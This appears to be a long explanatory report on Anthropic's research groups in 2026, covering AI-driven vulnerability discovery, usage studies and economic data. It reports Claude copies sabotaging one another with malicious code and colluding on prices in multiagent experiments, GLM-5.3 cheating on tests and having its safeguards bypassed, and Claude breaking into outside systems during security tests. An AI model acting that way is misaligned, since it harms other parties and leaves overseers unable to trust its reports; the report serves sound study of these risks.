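This route has limits. Anthropic stated an expectation but did not commit to sharing every finding with the trustees, or to sharing findings before it makes a decision. In Mowshowitz's reading, if the trustees acted on the research against management's wishes, the founders and employees together could overrule them. The annual report on the company's public benefit, which Anthropic (2026) first published in October, closes with commentary from the Trust. The trustees could use that commentary to tell the public which of the Institute's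 findings they relied on.

### What the agenda leaves open

Anthropic called this a "living agenda" that it would revise as evidence accumulated and people sent feedback. In late August, the published version was still dated May 7. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), issued on July 22, is a separate document. It covers $200 million for outside research on how to prepare society for AI's economic effects and doesn't replace any of the Institute's questions.

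None of the questions has a deadline. That is reasonable for a question like the future of paid work, which no one can settle by a fixed date, but Anthropic could have set dates for its data releases. Anthropic also doesn't say who approves a study for publication, whether managers can change or delay it, or whether researchers may publish it elsewhere if the company refuses to publish it.

Such rules would matter most for findings that could hurt sales. For instance, Anthropic asks how to detect whether people's critical thinking gets worse as they defer to AI. If the Institute found that heavy users of Claude become worse at spotting errors, schools and employers would want to know, and some might stop paying for Claude.

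Anthropic's public benefit charter gives its directors a legal basis for publishing such a study but doesn't require them to. Anthropic went public on November 19 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). A damaging study could now move the share price within minutes, so the company's lawyers will probably want to read it before it is published.

Publishing the questions in advance makes it somewhat harder for Anthropic to hide unfavorable results, because outsiders can notice if it never answers one, such as its question about critical thinking. Medical regulators require companies to register many clinical trials before they begin, partly for the same reason. But a trial's register entry describes a particular study and when it should end. Anthropic listed only questions, so outsiders can't tell whether it has suppressed a result or never did the research.

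## What has the Frontier Red Team found about AI and security?

The Frontier Red Team has found that AI now discovers serious software flaws much faster than people can fix them. In a study published days before the Institute's launch, Claude found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. A newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, then helped find thousands more in widely used software. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. By then, a Chinese model that anyone can download had also nearly matched Mythos Preview at building attacks.

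### Testing for the most a model can do

A red team plays the attacker to expose weaknesses. Anthropic's team, led by Logan Graham, focuses on risks to national security, especially in cybersecurity and biology (Wang, 2025, *Anthropic's Frontier Red Team Evaluates AI Risks in Cybersecurity and Biosecurity*). Anthropic was doing this kind of work by 2023, when biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of Claude.

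A capability test is meant to find the most a model can do in favorable conditions, because a determined attacker would try to create those conditions. Testers give the model good tools and plenty of time, and run it repeatedly. Ordinary product testing, by contrast, checks whether a product reliably does what customers want. If a model breaks into a browser even twice in several hundred tries, that is a warning, although a product that worked so rarely would be useless.

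A model that fails such a test might have succeeded with better tools, so a failure is weaker evidence than a pass. In 2025 the team found that models with no special cybersecurity training could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of computers once they had a suitable toolkit, so a test without the toolkit would have understated their abilities.

Anthropic's blog on the team's research also describes cybersecurity evaluations of Claude 4 and a month in which Claude ran a small automated store in the company's office. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into real outside systems during some security tests.

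### The Firefox study

In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark that asks models to reproduce known security flaws, so the team chose Firefox as a harder test. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) quotes a statement from Graham explaining that security researchers had examined the browser for decades, so any serious flaws Claude found there would be informative.

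The team first gave Claude old versions of Firefox and asked it to find flaws that people had already reported. Claude Opus 4.6 found a high percentage of them. But it may have been remembering descriptions of those flaws from its training data, so the team then asked it to find new flaws in the current version.

Claude reported a bug in Firefox after 20 minutes. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed it, and by the time they submitted it, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the program. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, encouraged the team to send everything in bulk without checking each case. Claude scanned nearly 6,000 files in total, and the team sent 112 reports.

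Mozilla classed 22 of the reported bugs as security vulnerabilities, 14 of them high severity. Those 14 are equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. The other 90 or so reports described crashes and logic errors that were not security problems.

The team also tested whether Claude could write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to carry out an attack. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000, and two succeeded. Both worked only in a test environment where the team had removed some of a modern browser's defenses, including the sandbox, which limits the damage an attack can do. Firefox's normal defenses would have stopped them.

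Anthropic concluded that defenders had the advantage, because Claude was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. It added that this gap was unlikely to last long, and the gap lasted about a month.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic did not release it to the public. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access through Project Glasswing so they could start work before attackers had a similar model.

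The partners found more than ten thousand high- and critical-severity flaws in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single Firefox release, more than ten times as many as it had fixed with Opus 4.6's help two releases earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistage cyberattacks.

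Outsiders can't check most of the ten thousand flaws. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco often fix their own products quietly, and that only Anthropic's separate search of open-source software can be measured from outside. Mozilla's results are public, though, and make the overall claim more believable.

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22 the model had found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% deserved the rating. If the same share of all 6,202 deserved it, the search had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. One was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and could have let a criminal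 set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library's maintainers have fixed it.

Todd writes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a program that gives verified security professionals looser safeguards, creating three tiers of access.

### The weakness in HAWK

In July 2026 Mythos Preview found a different kind of flaw, in the mathematics of a cryptographic scheme called HAWK rather than in a program's code. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

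According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model worked with one researcher for 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000, and found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each lost bit halves the work an attacker must do. Cutting a scheme from 128 bits to 64, for example, would make it about 18 billion billion times easier to break.

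PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. It is unclear whether the researcher was on the Frontier Red Team or in another part of Anthropic. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so there was nothing to patch, but flaws in software that people already use take much longer to deal with.

### Coordinated disclosure and its bottleneck

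Publishing a flaw before there is a fix helps attackers, but a developer with no deadline may never fix it. Under coordinated disclosure, the software industry's compromise, the finder tells the developer privately and waits 90 days before publishing. If a patch comes out sooner, the finder publishes about 45 days after that, so users have time to install it. Anthropic follows this convention, with a seven-day deadline for critical flaws that attackers are already exploiting, according to SC Media.

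The possible vulnerabilities Claude finds normally go to one of six outside security firms. The firm reproduces the problem, judges how severe it is and writes a report for the people who maintain the project. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without this check, for instance when they ask for them.

Anthropic uses a public ledger to record flaws it has found but cannot yet safely describe. Each entry begins as a hash, a string of characters computed from a file containing the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the file has not changed.

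The company also publishes running totals on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on the first ones to a mailing list on open-source security, and the latest are from Anthropic (2026):

| Flaws in open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates Claude found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
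| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 12% of reported flaws, up from 6%, but the number still waiting for a patch had tripled. Volunteers maintain many of these projects. In May, a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly. Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

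Checking the candidates was also a bottleneck. By October 8, people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). That day the Frontier Red Team launched OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans participating projects and sends them the model's reports without human review. In *OSS Scanner*, Anthropic recommends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

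OSS Scanner sends reports out sooner, but leaves maintainers to check them. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet. By early November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that curl had published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low severity and nine were awaiting a decision. On October 26, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because it was getting so many from all sources.

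Some maintainers have also received reports of the same flaw more than once. In early October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports, but the November dashboard counts only 3,225 sent directly. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company stopped counting many reported findings because they turned out to duplicate others it had made.

AI could in principle also write the patches, but it isn't yet reliable at it. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 to fix six complex, high-impact flaws under varying conditions. Both models had a low success rate. Their patches often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take, or changed how the program behaved. The models may do better on simpler flaws, but a maintainer still has to review every patch.

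### VulnCheck's count

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, has tracked Glasswing's results since April. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he reported that the ledger listed just 217 flaws as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that it listed another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported but not marked as fixed. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment by the time the article appeared.

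VulnCheck and Anthropic agree on how many flaws Anthropic has reported, since 217 and 4,866 add up to 5,083, almost exactly the dashboard's total. They differ on how many have been fixed. Anthropic counts 629, which includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Cornelißen found that only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger.

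The higher number is probably closer to the truth. An earlier review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. By November the ledger had gained 15 fixes and the dashboard 208, so the ledger seems to lag well behind. Garrity's own list, which draws on more sources, has 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and developers often publish a vulnerability when they release the fix. Anthropic publishes both numbers and could clear up the confusion by explaining the difference.

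VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which is unfair to the maintainers because they have not seen most of the candidates. They have fixed 12% of the flaws Anthropic has reported to them according to the dashboard, or 4% according to the ledger.

Garrity's criticisms of quality are stronger. Among the flaws that had ratings from both Claude and maintainers in the ledger in September, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. This is a serious problem for maintainers deciding what to fix first.

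Garrity also questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real. That figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total. It also counts flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. It is therefore a poor guide to the unreviewed reports that OSS Scanner sends out, as curl's experience suggests. Anthropic discloses what the figure covers and counts, and calls the number of patches a more reliable measure. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest, but its main figures match Anthropic's published records.

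### How quickly the capability spread

Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because it expected other developers to build similar models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, introduced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, at first only to selected security partners. By early September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai had released the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

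The Frontier Red Team published its study of GLM-5.3 on September 29. Fasano and colleagues found that the model, like Mythos Preview, was good at building complete exploits on its own. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In simulated tests, simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

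Better safeguards would have helped only so much, because people who download a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing.

GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but much lower at exploiting them (54.4% to 78.0%), according to test results in Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here, as it does in the wider debate over open-weight models. It listed the study under both "Frontier Red Team" and "Policy" on its website, which makes the distinction it drew in March between research and advocacy less clear.

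However, outside tests support the main finding. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own assessment 12 days earlier and judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. The security firm Irregular saw the model succeed at multistage attacks, but in separate tests the model broke instructions and cheated to get correct answers, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Some of its benchmark scores may therefore be too high.

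Government testers had already found that open-weight models were catching up. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag behind closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

### Does AI favor attackers or defenders?

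The public evidence so far suggests that defenders have gained more from AI than attackers. Mozilla and other well-staffed developers have fixed record numbers of flaws. Joshua Saxe, who founded Meta's team for testing AI's cyber capabilities, also thinks AI has favored defenders so far, according to ChinaTalk. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whose argument Blanco summarizes, pointed out that by October 6 nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3, which he thinks weakens the case for banning open models.

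That is reassuring but not conclusive. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no record with its developer, and victims may not learn which tools the attackers used. A month is also a short time to plan, carry out and discover a serious attack.

Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. But Glasswing is meant to get flaws fixed before attackers use them, so the number would also be low if the program were working. A researcher would need to know how many of the flaws attackers would have found without Anthropic to determine which explanation is right.

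The balance also depends on who has to fix the software. Mozilla has paid engineers and can send an update to hundreds of millions of users. A volunteer project may have one maintainer with a few free hours a week, and a hospital that uses the project's code may not install the fix for months. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats.

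Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start, which lasted about five months for building exploits. Two months after it ended, more than 4,400 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers were still unpatched, and Anthropic had not yet reported most of its candidate flaws. Attackers can use GLM-5.3 to search the same open-source code, and they don't have to wait for anyone to review what they find.

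## What has the Societal Impacts team learned about how people use AI?

People bring a lot of consequential work to Claude, usually stay in charge of that work, and, as they gain experience, give AI agents more freedom, according to research by the Societal Impacts team and outside groups using its data. When the team interviewed nearly 81,000 users, their most common worry was that AI is unreliable. Most of the team's other figures come from Claude reading and labelling conversations that researchers may not read themselves, so Claude's mistakes are hard to catch.

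### From Clio to Anthropic Insights

Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude could show how people use AI, but there are far too many for people to read, and reading them would invade users' privacy. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that has Claude read the conversations and gives researchers only the overall patterns. Jack Clark co-wrote the paper. In August 2026 Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights but kept its basic design.

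Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a post that accompanied the paper, describes four steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as what the user wants done. Anthropic calls each question a facet.
2. The tool groups similar answers into clusters. If a question is multiple-choice, it just counts the answers.
3. Claude writes a title and a short description for each cluster, leaving out private details.
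4. The tool sorts the clusters into broader categories that researchers can browse.

The tool drops any cluster with too few users or conversations, and Claude checks the descriptions for identifying details before a researcher sees them. In an early test on a million conversations, more than 10% were about building web and mobile applications, more than 7% about teaching and learning, and nearly 6% about business strategy and operations.

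Anthropic also uses the tool to enforce its rules, under looser privacy limits that let authorized safety staff trace a suspicious cluster to individual accounts. In 2024 they found and removed a network of automated accounts that was producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules.

### From conversations to a published figure

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, a Stanford University study, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the tool to measure how much is at stake in the work people give Claude. Anthropic drew a random sample of 249,834 conversations held on Claude.ai between April 25 and May 9, 2026.

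Suppose one of them was a request to draft a contract with a supplier. Claude would first consider whether a mistake could be undone, who would see the result, and how much harm an error could do. It would then put the conversation in one of four tiers, or record that it contained no task to assess. A signed contract is hard to undo and binds another company, so this one would probably land in one of the top two tiers. The researchers would never see the contract or the request, only the total for each tier:

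| Tier | Share of assessable conversations |
|---|---|
| Ephemeral: private and fully reversible | 20% |
| Operational: moderate stakes, partly reversible | 24% |
| Consequential: affects outsiders or is hard to undo | 44% |
| High stakes: irreversible, or a major public, financial or legal impact | 12% |

The last two rows add up to the published figure of 56%, which excludes the 34% of conversations that contained no task to assess. Only about 37% of all conversations in the sample reached the consequential tier. Anthropic was therefore wrong to write, in its summary of the study, that "over half of Claude conversations" involved consequential tasks.

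The threshold for "consequential" is also fairly low, so a cover letter could qualify because an employer will read it. The high-stakes tier is a better indicator of serious work. Legal and financial guidance had the most high-stakes work, at about 24% of conversations.

Shao and colleagues found that the user led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations. Users accepted Claude's output unchanged in 21% of ephemeral conversations and 13% of high-stakes ones, and the high-stakes conversations were nearly twice as long. People handed over more control when a mistake would be easy to spot. For example, Claude did most of the work in 59% of conversations about making presentation slides.

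About half of conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or an error, and in 79% of those the user tried to fix the problem. The researchers conclude that the workforce is engaging with AI instead of passively deferring to it. Their sample can't fully support that conclusion, because it included schoolwork and personal advice but no business accounts.

### What can go wrong when Claude does the labelling

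Claude will answer almost any question it is given about a conversation, even if the conversation doesn't contain the answer. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of asking how each user feels about running. Claude might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user seems to prefer sitting still and therefore dislikes running.

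This does the most damage in research on harm. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault every time, and problems will look far more common than they are. Cluster descriptions can also be exaggerated, partly because descriptions that clearly identify harmful behavior are "slightly preferred" under the tool's instructions.

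Anthropic's researchers deal with this by rewording their questions over several weeks. The Stanford group had to test its questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI models. For each question, the group labelled ten conversations by hand and compared the labels with Claude's. They matched only a little over half the time at first, so the group reworded the questions until all the labels matched.

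That is a weak test, because a question adjusted to fit ten conversations may still fail on the next ten. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading results on real Claude conversations. The Stanford group also ran its questions on 10,000 more WildChat conversations, but it checked only whether the answers varied, not whether they were right, so the error rate behind the 56% is unknown.

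### How much freedom people give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the team's largest study of AI agents, came out in February, three weeks before the Institute's launch. The team used sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which it could follow in full, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls from businesses that build Claude into their own software. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running a program or sending a message. The team could see each tool call in the sample but not how the calls fitted together.

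Half the time, Claude Code worked for about 45 seconds or less before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of these stretches rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat. It rose smoothly instead of jumping when Anthropic released a new model, so better models probably weren't the only cause. Users may also have come to trust Claude with bigger jobs.

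By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched this off completely in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from checking every step to intervening when something goes wrong.

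That is plausible, but the two groups may have differed from the start. The approval figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust Claude when they began. Following the same people over time would show which explanation is correct.

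Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer users a choice between approaches.

The team's figures on risk are reassuring on average. Claude judged that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, that a human was involved in 73%, and that only 0.8% were irreversible. Human involvement is probably lower than that, because checks showed that Claude sometimes saw a human where there was none. It was also less common in complex work (67% of tool calls) than in the simplest work (87%). Some of the riskiest clusters appeared to be security tests, but the team couldn't tell a test from a real attack.

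Anthropic concluded that people give models less freedom than the models can handle, partly because Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, while even the longest stretches of work in Claude Code lasted around 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because time horizons measure human working time. Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while they intervened less often.

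The study also advises governments not to require human approval of every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. The findings give some support to that advice, but Anthropic sells agents and would benefit if governments followed it.

### What 81,000 users hoped and feared

Usage records show what people do with AI but not why, so the team also interviews them. It built Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that asks set questions and follows up on the answers. Anthropic first tried it with 1,250 professionals. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to take part, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did. Unlike the conversations in Anthropic Insights, these interviews were available for a small group of researchers to read, with participants' consent and after identifying details were removed.

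Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes its research as the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever conducted. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* finds the claim plausible, since the largest earlier studies had at most about 60,000 participants.

Claude sorted the answers. It gave each person one main hope but could record any number of worries, so the two halves of this table can't be compared directly:

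| Main hope | Share | Worry | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing better work | 18.8% | Unreliable answers | 26.7% |
| Personal growth and wellbeing | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Managing daily life | 13.5% | Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
| More free time | 11.1% | Declining ability to think | 16.3% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Lack of laws and oversight | 14.7% |

Many people first talked about productivity, then explained that they really wanted more time with their families. About 81% said AI had already taken a step towards what they hoped for. Fewer people worried about AI escaping control or causing human extinction (6.7%) than about AI being too restricted (11.7%).

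The same people often described both a benefit and the harm that goes with it. Those who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. A third of participants mentioned that AI helps people learn, and nearly all of that group had experienced this. Half as many feared that AI weakens people's thinking, and just under half of those who feared this had seen it happen. Teachers were two and a half to three times as likely as the average participant to have seen it.

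These reports are relevant to the Institute's question about critical thinking, but they can't answer it, because people may not notice their own skills fading and teachers may blame AI for a decline that has other causes. To answer it, researchers would have to test people's reasoning before and after months of heavy AI use.

About two-thirds of participants had a positive view of AI overall. People in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America were less negative than those in Western Europe and North America, and concern about jobs was the best predictor of a negative view. The results probably lean towards optimism because all the participants were Claude users and the interviewer asked about their hopes before asking what might threaten them. When Anthropic surveyed Americans in general, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

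Anthropic wrote that the interviews inform how it builds Claude. It gave further research and existing programs as examples, but no product changes. In one follow-up study, it will ask users over time whether Claude is making their lives better.

### The values Claude expresses

The team has also studied Claude's answers. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) had Claude list the values that showed in its answers, such as honesty or encouragement, and found 3,307. That was too many to compare between models, so for Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, the team combined similar values to get 339. They then had Claude mark which ones appeared in each of 309,815 conversations about subjective matters, like whether to take a new job.

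The team then looked for values that tended to appear together. Warm answers were often encouraging too, but less often rigorous, so the team made warmth and rigor the two ends of one of four scales. The others run from deference to caution, from depth to brevity, and from candor about uncertainty to getting the job done. Together, the four scales account for only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed.

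Claude Opus 4.7 was the most cautious of the three models tested and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most deferential. They were 0.38 standard deviations apart, a small difference. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen answer from Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than one from Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were identical.

Claude's values also varied with language, even after the team adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Someone who asks in Hindi for feedback on a business plan may therefore come away more hopeful than someone who asks in Russian. Anthropic doesn't know what causes this variation or how much of it is desirable. Claude may be following the manners of each language's speakers, or its training may work less well in languages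 with less data.

In its May agenda, the Institute asked how the values a model expresses relate to its training, and how much a written "constitution" influences them. The study gives researchers a way to measure the values a model expresses, but it doesn't trace any difference back to training. Matt Botvinick, who leads the Institute's work on law, co-wrote the study, so the two teams appear to be working together.

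### Agents dealing with other agents

The agenda also assigned the Societal Impacts team a question about how AI agents behave towards one another. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team gave the first substantial answer in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which relied on experiments instead of usage data. That choice makes sense because large groups of agents are still rare in ordinary use.

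In one experiment, three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite a program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others. They soon assumed their rivals were obstructing them on purpose, and began locking one another out and planting malicious code. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times with each model. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

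In another experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. Copies of one model may collude because they reason alike, without the trust that members of a human cartel need.

Groups also made worse decisions than single agents. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, for instance in hiring. The facts shared by all four favored the wrong option, but each agent had private facts that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, and groups of other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time.

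All the agents were versions of Claude in artificial settings. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more because they will have different histories and come from different companies. However, the researchers based the sabotage experiment on behavior they had seen in real use.

### The pilot for outside researchers

The Stanford study was part of a pilot that Anthropic described in August 2026. Three outside groups designed their own studies: the Stanford group, the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR. Anthropic paid for each study and ran it on about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

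The Oxford group studied how people feel while using Claude. It found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. This doesn't show which caused the other, because cheerful users may also make Claude warmer.

METR studied how much time coding agents save. Its earlier paper, *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), defined a "time savings factor" as the estimated time a task takes without AI divided by the estimated time with it. A three-hour task finished in one hour has a factor of 3. Early results from the pilot suggest that newer models save more time than older ones. METR used Claude to estimate how long people would have needed, and checked that the estimates rose and fell with developers' real times in an earlier study. The estimates could pass that check and still be consistently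 too high, which would inflate the savings. Neither METR nor the Oxford group had finished its write-up by August.

The groups had much less access than Anthropic's own staff:

- They could not read any conversations or run the tool themselves. They received only descriptions of clusters, totals and cross-tabulations.
- They could not revise their questions after seeing results from Claude users, because each new attempt would have needed another privacy review.
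- They got no data from business customers. METR's sample included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.
- They did not see clusters that described how users got around Claude's safeguards. In each study, Anthropic altered or removed clusters covering 3% to 4% of conversations, and told the researchers why.

Anthropic also removed one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading answers. Its contracts with the groups allowed it to review their work only for privacy, dangerous information, confidential information and accuracy, and left them free to publish unflattering results. But the Societal Impacts team made the final decision about which data to share.

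Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the data. They failed, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic then published the data the three groups had received. People outside the company can now reanalyze the totals, but they can't check whether Claude labelled the conversations correctly.

Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive, and has not decided how far to expand it. It chose the first three groups partly because it already knew them, and now has a form for other interested researchers. In future studies, it plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a cluster. That will protect people better but also hide more of the rare uses of Claude, including dangerous ones that only a few people have tried.

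## What has the Economic Research team found about jobs and growth?

The Economic Research team has found no clear sign that AI is raising unemployment in the United States, but companies that use Claude told the team's interviewers that they are hiring less. Its economists have published three scenarios for 2030 instead of a forecast, with unemployment ranging from 3.9% to 11.9%. The team's best-known data cover what people use Claude for and are a poor guide to who is losing work.

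### How the Economic Index works

For the Economic Index, Claude reads a sample of conversations and matches each one to an entry on the US Department of Labor's standard list of job tasks. The list links tasks to occupations, so the team can see which occupations' tasks people use Claude for. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic found more than 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, but the ten most common made up 24% of conversations.

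Claude also sorts conversations by how the user worked with it. In automation, Claude does the task with little or no input from the user. This covers single instructions ("translate this document") and feedback loops, in which the user just asks for changes. In augmentation, the user collaborates with Claude, for example by developing an idea over several turns, learning something or getting comments on a draft.

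In the same report, Anthropic added five measures that it calls economic primitives. Claude produces them by answering the same questions about every conversation. An outside summary, *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), gives fuller definitions:

- **Task complexity:** how long a person would need without AI, and whether the conversation contains more than one task.
- **Skill level:** how many years of education someone needs to understand the user's prompt and Claude's answer.
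- **Purpose:** work, education or personal use.
- **Autonomy:** how much the user leaves to Claude.
- **Success:** whether Claude judges that it completed the task.

Success is probably the least reliable of these, because Claude is grading its own work and rarely learns what happened afterwards.

### Marketing managers as an example

If someone asks Claude to plan a product launch, Claude labels the conversation as work and matches it to a task that marketing managers typically do. The conversation counts as automation if the user asks for a finished plan and takes it, and as augmentation if the user spends an hour weighing options with Claude.

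In its June report, Anthropic found that conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations tended to use more tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, though there were many exceptions. Conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as those matched to the worst-paid third. In the best-paid group, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. For example, conversations about the tasks of marketing managers, who earn about $80 an hour, used roughly 2.5 times as many tokens as those about the tasks of editors, who earn about $37.

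Anthropic thinks this looks more like augmentation than replacement because people put in more work along with Claude. That is reasonable for the person using Claude, but a manager who works closely with it for an afternoon may no longer need the assistant who used to draft the plan.

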